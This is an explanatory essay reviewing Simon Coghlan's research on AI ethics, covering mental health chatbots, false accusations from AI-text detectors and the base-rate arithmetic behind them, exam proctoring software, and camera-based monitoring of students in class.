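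Coghlan and colleagues hold that mental illness magnifies such risks. People with a mental illness often have less secure work and face more stigma and isolation, so a poorly tested product adds to their disadvantage, which is unjust as well as harmful. Illness can also impair their understanding of what they are agreeing to when they share their data. And a chatbot may draw someone away from human care that would have helped more. One could add that isolated people might seem to benefit most from an emotional bond with a chatbot, but may also be harmed most if they misunderstand it.

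### What designers and practitioners should do

The review makes four recommendations, addressed to those who design, sell or use the chatbots in practice:

- They should define the problem and weigh the risks before building anything, accept that the answer may be not to build it, and repeat the exercise when they repurpose or retire a system.
- They should match the evidence to the stakes and disclose how strong it is. A chatbot for people at high risk may need clinical trials, while one for people who are mildly unwell may need less.
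- They should explain what data they collect, keep it secure, and train on data that represents the people who will use the product.
- They should plan for disclosures of crime. One option is software that scans everything users type and passes worrying passages to an experienced person, who decides whether to report them.

The scanning proposal is the most concrete and probably the most difficult. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain a genuine disclosure, and the software catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 90 genuine cases and 999 false alarms, so only about one flagged conversation in twelve would contain a genuine disclosure. A human reviewer could sort them, but only by reading more than a thousand private conversations, which conflicts with the review's own concern for privacy. Coghlan and colleagues accept that their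 principles can conflict and that someone has to exercise judgement. Their framework helps a designer identify the competing considerations, but it doesn't settle how many false alarms are too many.

### How the review has aged

The review describes the support that many chatbots offered in 2023 as fairly generic, like a self-help book. That criticism is much weaker now, because an LLM can tailor its reply to what the user has just typed. But tailored replies are also more likely to make users feel understood, which makes the worry about false impressions more pressing.

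The recommendations also assume that somebody set out to build a mental health chatbot or chose to offer one to patients. Many people who talk to a chatbot about their troubles may be using a general-purpose product. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* notes that some people already use conversational AI in place of a human therapist, although even purpose-built therapy chatbots aren't intended to replace one. A company that never meant to offer therapy can say it had no therapeutic purpose to weigh. That excuse looks weak once the company knows how people use its product, and the principle of avoiding harm then gives it reason to act.

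Research on these products has often neglected the questions that the review raised. *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth* found that 35 of 39 studies did not address ethical matters such as privacy, confidentiality and safety. In one study that did monitor safety, researchers asked parents at 2, 4, 8 and 12 weeks whether their child had gone to hospital or an emergency department because of depression or anxiety. One parent in the intervention group reported an emergency visit, after which the teenager went home. A single visit is not evidence that the chatbot did harm. But researchers who never ask such questions will miss any harm that occurs, leaving designers with only the benefit side of the comparison that Coghlan and colleagues recommend.

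Ferrario and colleagues report that media accounts of severe harm involving AI companions have drawn more public attention to the risks, so those who sell companion chatbots now have less excuse for not asking about them. The researchers also find little empirical work that connects the effects of human-like cues to specific advice on design. Designers can learn from the literature that such cues carry risks, but not reliably which ones to remove for which users.

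Patients may also be affected by AI they never talk to, such as software that helps a doctor interpret a scan. Coghlan discussed informing patients about AI tools in his 2026 article in *JAMA*. The principles of the 2023 review suggest that a doctor's duty to tell patients is strongest when an error could do serious harm and the patient could act on the information, for example by refusing the tool or asking for a second opinion. The duty is weaker for software that only arranges appointments, unless it also passes on the patient's data.

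## Misplaced trust, false accusations and academic integrity

A duty to disclose AI use guards against mistaking a machine's work for a person's, but people also make the opposite mistake. In July 2025, Coghlan and human-computer interaction researcher Lucy Sparrow argued in *The Conversation* that gullibility and cynicism about AI content both do harm.

### Two opposite mistakes

One of their cases is the cover art for Little Droid, a video game from the studio Stamina Zero. PlayStation's YouTube channel published the game's launch trailer in April 2025, with the cover art as its thumbnail. Commenters thought the game looked interesting but "ruined" by AI art, according to The Guardian's *A real issue* (2025). The developer Lana Ro told The Guardian that a real person had made the picture.

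Coghlan and Sparrow also describe musicians and a photographer whom others wrongly accused of using AI, students who came under suspicion over their essays, and real evidence of wrongdoing that people dismissed as fake. The two mistakes hurt different people:

| | Misplaced trust | Misplaced distrust |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | Believing AI output that is false or fake | Rejecting human or authentic work as AI-made |
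| Example | A reader accepts a faked video or an invented fact | Viewers reject an artist's cover art, or a lecturer suspects an honest essay |
| Who is hurt | The believer, and anyone the fake misrepresents | The artist or student, and victims whose evidence nobody believes |
| Who may gain | The person who made or spread the fake | The wrongdoer whom the evidence would have exposed |

Someone who becomes more suspicious of everything will mistake machine-made work for human work less often, but will wrongly doubt human work more often. Only better information about the particular picture or essay reduces both mistakes. AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine made something, are meant to provide that information. But in *AI on Trial*, a radio interview with Coghlan that followed the article, 2SER listed flawed detectors among the reasons human and machine-made work are getting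 harder to tell apart.

### How often a detector accuses the wrong student

The harm a detector does depends on its error rates and on how many of the essays are AI-written. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written (these numbers are illustrative and don't come from Coghlan). A detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 900. The result is 90 correct accusations and 18 wrong ones, so one in six is wrong.

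If only 20 of the essays are AI-written, the same detector makes 18 correct accusations and about 20 wrong ones, so just over half of the accused students are innocent. In general, if a share p of the essays is AI-written, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the share of accusations that are wrong is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp). A lecturer who hears "2 per cent false positives" may conclude that an accused student is 98 per cent likely to be guilty, which is false in both cases.

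A detector's score can cause similar confusion. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI.

The best detectors now do better than the one in the illustration. In 2026 Epoch AI tested three of them on AI text and on 495 passages written by humans before ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 per cent. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The passages were also blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, which may differ from student essays.

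Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution should first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate and then look for a tool that stays under that cap. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. If a tool wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of human-written essays and caught 90 per cent of AI-written ones, about one accusation in 21 would be wrong in the class with 100 AI-written essays, and still about one in five in the class with 20.

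A university that picks a poor tool gets far less accurate results. Open-source detectors in the same study misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text as AI-generated, according to BFI's research brief on the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Park, Jeong and Kim tested 13 detectors on academic writing by non-native English speakers and found false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Professional editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', though the authors and content stayed the same.

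*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native speakers. Critics of detectors often cite an earlier test, from 2023, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of essays by such writers, but the result is weak evidence about current products.

Small error rates also add up, because students hand in many essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for single essays written before ChatGPT, but higher rates for whole applications, which contain several. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest essays, and its errors are independent, a student who writes 30 essays over a degree has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. The errors probably aren't independent, because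 a student whose natural style resembles AI text may get flagged repeatedly while most classmates never do.

Detectors have much more trouble with essays that a student wrote and AI polished. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an LLM improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the polished versions, depending on their period, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. The researchers then ran the polished abstracts, and others that the LLM had written from scratch, through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. The two detectors flagged at most about 4 per cent of the results.

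In the illustration, a catch rate of 4 per cent would mean 4 correct accusations and 18 wrong ones in the class with 100 AI-written essays. Karr and colleagues tested abstracts and one humanizer, and their polishing went further than correcting grammar, so the exact figures may not carry over to coursework. The pattern is still bad for universities, because a student who openly polishes an essay is more likely to be accused than one who disguises an AI-written one.

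Coghlan and Sparrow's concern about students therefore needs some updating. The best detectors seldom flag work written without AI. The students most at risk of a false accusation are those who used AI in a way their university may well allow.

### What Coghlan and Sparrow propose

Coghlan and Sparrow call for regulation that requires AI companies and platforms to be transparent. They also want users to develop what Aristotle called practical wisdom.

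Transparency duties reduce gullibility more than cynicism. If a platform has to label AI images, fewer people will fall for them. But the artist behind Little Droid had no AI use to declare, and a missing label wouldn't have convinced viewers who suspected the studio of hiding something. People in that position need evidence of how they worked, such as sketches or earlier drafts. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend that universities treat detector output as weak evidence and pair any flag with the student's drafting history.

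In Aristotle's ethics, practical wisdom is the ability, acquired through experience, to judge what to do when no rule settles the matter. The concept suits an argument about two opposite faults because Aristotle placed many virtues between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

Practical wisdom won't help someone tell a real photograph from a fake one, but it can help them decide what to do while they remain unsure. A viewer who suspects that AI made a game's cover can ask the studio or say nothing, because waiting does little harm, whereas a public accusation can damage someone's livelihood. A message that appears to come from a relative who urgently needs money calls for a different response, such as ringing the relative on a known number.

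The advice is less useful to people who must reach a verdict. A lecturer on a misconduct panel has to decide eventually, and can't determine who wrote the essay just by being sensible. People also learn little from experience unless they find out whether they were right, and a commenter who wrongly accuses an artist may never find out.

Some evidence suggests that people with relevant expertise can identify AI-generated text well. eSchool News (2025) describes a contest between five detectors and five people who knew both generative AI and language analysis well. Only one detector, Pangram, outperformed all five people. This small contest doesn't show how long such expertise takes to acquire or whether it extends to images.

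The psychologist Ruth Mayo recommends pausing before accepting or rejecting a claim and making accuracy the priority. According to *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025), she acknowledges that this works only for people with relevant prior knowledge. The people who turn to AI for advice may be the ones who lack it.

### Distrust of a system that works

Coghlan and Sparrow treat distrust of something authentic as a mistake. Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust can be justified even when a system does exactly what its makers say. They imagine a program that independent agencies have certified and that a health insurer uses to estimate people's risk of future illness and set premiums. A customer may still reasonably distrust the program because the insurer has a financial motive to overestimate risks, even if it never does so.

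The customer distrusts the way the insurer uses the program, but might trust the same program if a doctor used it. Paaßen and colleagues therefore treat distrust as an attitude towards a practice, including who holds power in it, rather than a judgement of a machine.

This exposes a gap in Coghlan and Sparrow's account without contradicting it. They are concerned with whether a picture, essay or recording is genuine, but correcting every factual mistake would not resolve the insurance customer's complaint. A student could make a similar complaint about a very accurate detector, because the university decides to use it and accepts a risk of error, while the student bears the consequences.

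Healthy distrust, as Paaßen and colleagues call it, also has to rest on something the person trusts. A doctor can doubt an AI diagnosis because it conflicts with clinical experience. Someone without expertise may have no such basis for doubt, and someone without power may be unable to act on a justified doubt, such as a clerk whose employer requires staff to follow the software. Paaßen and colleagues conclude that individual attitudes often aren't enough and that institutions and regulators have to act. This gives Coghlan and Sparrow good reason to put more weight on the regulatory part of their remedy than on wisdom.

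### Software that watches exams

Coghlan had examined software that casts suspicion on students before ChatGPT existed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many universities adopted software to supervise exams that students sat at home. Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2021) analysed the ethics of this software at length in *Good Proctor or “Big Brother”?*. That November, Coghlan, Paterson and colleagues (2021) presented the argument to general readers in *Unis are using artificial intelligence to keep students sitting exams honest* and added results from their own tests.

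The student installs a program that takes over the computer's camera and microphone. Depending on the product, it may also capture the screen, block web pages and analyse typing. The student shows an identity card and may have to turn the device in a full circle to scan the room. Developers train the AI component on videos of ordinary behaviour and of behaviour that looks like misconduct, such as talking or repeatedly glancing away. It flags behaviour that resembles misconduct for a person to check, during the exam or later from the recording. A flag shows only that a student did something unusual, such as muttering, which people also do when they think.

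Coghlan, Miller and Paterson take the case for the software seriously. Cheating is unfair to honest students and pressures them to cheat too. Online exams can also help parents, students with limited mobility and those who live far from a campus. But Coghlan and his co-authors raise three main objections to the software.

The fairness objection is that the software burdens some students more than others. Some lack a fast internet connection or a private room, and in one incident 41 per cent of students had technical problems. Face recognition can be less accurate for darker skin, which might keep a student out of the exam. People with disabilities may move their eyes or heads in ways the software flags.

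Defenders of the software answer the privacy objection by saying that invigilators have always watched students closely. Coghlan and his co-authors reply that the comparison holds only for an invigilator who sits beside a student and stares at their face for the whole exam. The online invigilator can also see into a bedroom, and can pause and replay the video alone. Because people differ in what they consider private, the authors think the software needs a stronger justification when students feel invaded by it.

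An invigilator in an exam hall can warn two whispering students on the spot, which usually ends the matter, but a software flag that an examiner reviews afterwards can lead to a formal charge. Even an investigation that clears the student can be distressing and unfair if a machine's mistake prompted it. One company representative claimed that the software was more than 95 per cent accurate. As an illustration, if 8 of 400 students cheated in an exam, software that flagged 95 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest students would flag about 8 cheats and 20 honest students.

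The software may not stop determined cheats either. The researchers evaluated it and found that simple technical tricks got round many of its protections. Humanizers have since got round AI detectors too.

Coghlan, Miller and Paterson oppose unrestricted use of the software, but not all use. They want universities to ask whether another kind of assessment would work instead, whether some students could sit the exam in person, whether integrity would really suffer without the software, and whether informed students would accept it. They also want universities to consider whether such monitoring suits their role in society and whether they can phase it out.

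Universities that go ahead should explain to students how the software works and what happens to their data, audit its results, and give students a clear way to contest an accusation. Students also need real alternatives, because consent means little if refusal carries a penalty. A court in Amsterdam found that students there had no right to refuse. The authors infer that universities owe other protections to students they compel to take part.

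These conditions are sensible, but chatbots have made one of them harder to meet. In 2021 a take-home essay was an obvious substitute for a supervised exam. Now that a chatbot can write the essay, universities have more reason to supervise students, preferably with a human invigilator in the room.

### AI that watches students learn

In his 2026 papers on education, all with Bingyi Han as first author, Coghlan turns from exams to ordinary classes. Some companies promote camera systems that infer whether a student is attentive, confused or frustrated, so that software or a teacher can step in.

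Han and colleagues showed 132 Australian university students six short videos of such systems and asked them to imagine using each one. Two videos didn't mention any sensing. In the other four, the system tracked either the student's gaze or their facial expressions. The systems offered help as either a hint on the screen or an alert that a teacher would soon visit. The students rated each system on five-point scales.

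Once the students knew about the sensing, they rated the system much less favourably. Average agreement that it would make learning easier fell from 3.60 to 2.56, and agreement that it would make them anxious rose from 3.03 to 4.22. Whether the camera tracked gaze or emotion made no significant difference. The students preferred hints to visits from a teacher, mostly because they wanted to decide when to get help and feared embarrassment in front of others. One student said that monitoring would make them "act and force myself to look more attentive", which was itself a distraction.

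The students also chose the more worrying of two ethical problems in each of 15 pairings, which covered six concerns. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a concern of strength a is chosen over one of strength b with probability a / (a + b). The estimated strengths were 0.39 for autonomy, 0.27 for privacy, 0.09 each for transparency and benefit to learning, and 0.08 each for accuracy and fairness.

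Han and colleagues take autonomy's strength of 0.39 to mean that no single concern completely overshadows the others. This understates their result, because the six strengths add up to 1. Compared directly with fairness, which has a strength of 0.08, autonomy would rank higher about 83 per cent of the time (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.08)).

The researchers suggest that students may have ranked fairness low because they know little about algorithmic bias or simply want to avoid the sensing altogether, so the low rank doesn't show that the systems are fair. All the participants had English as their first language, so the study leaves out many international students. Everyone also watched the videos without sensing before the ones with it, which may have sharpened the contrast. The students were reacting to videos, not to a system they had used for a term.

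For *Ethical gaps and power dynamics in decision-making about AI adoption*, Han, Coghlan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 parents, school representatives and developers, but no students, about decisions to adopt monitoring systems in schools. They found that students had little say, that developers compromised under pressure from their organisations, and that school governors often knew too little about the technology to examine it properly. The researchers recommend teaching those involved more about AI ethics, which would help governors ask better questions but wouldn't by itself give students more say.

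The book chapter *The values of academic integrity in the era of monitoring AI* (Han, Coghlan and colleagues, 2026) draws on stories by 71 university students, who each continued a story that someone else had begun. This method is called story completion. The stories illustrate how monitoring might lead students to change their behaviour in ways that undermine honesty, trust and responsibility. Because the stories are invented, they reveal what students expect but can't show how often they would behave that way. Still, the chapter makes a good point about integrity, which universities usually discuss in connection with cheating and plagiarism. A student who fakes attention for a camera is also being dishonest, and the university has given that student a reason to do it.

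### Students' own use of ChatGPT

Coghlan has written much more about AI used to judge students than about students' use of chatbots. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Simon Coghlan* page shows a selection of his 91 scholarly works. The education items there concern AI that monitors students, and none is about students' use of ChatGPT. His article with Sparrow comes closest, but it deals with students under suspicion rather than what students should be free to do.

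Coghlan's 2021 arguments extend easily to a student who secretly hands in a chatbot's essay. Such a student treats honest classmates unfairly, tempts them to do the same and lowers the value of the degree. But those arguments apply only if the student broke a justified rule, so they don't settle whether a university should let students use ChatGPT to plan an argument or improve their English. Detectors are also least able to distinguish permitted help from cheating when the prose is polished.
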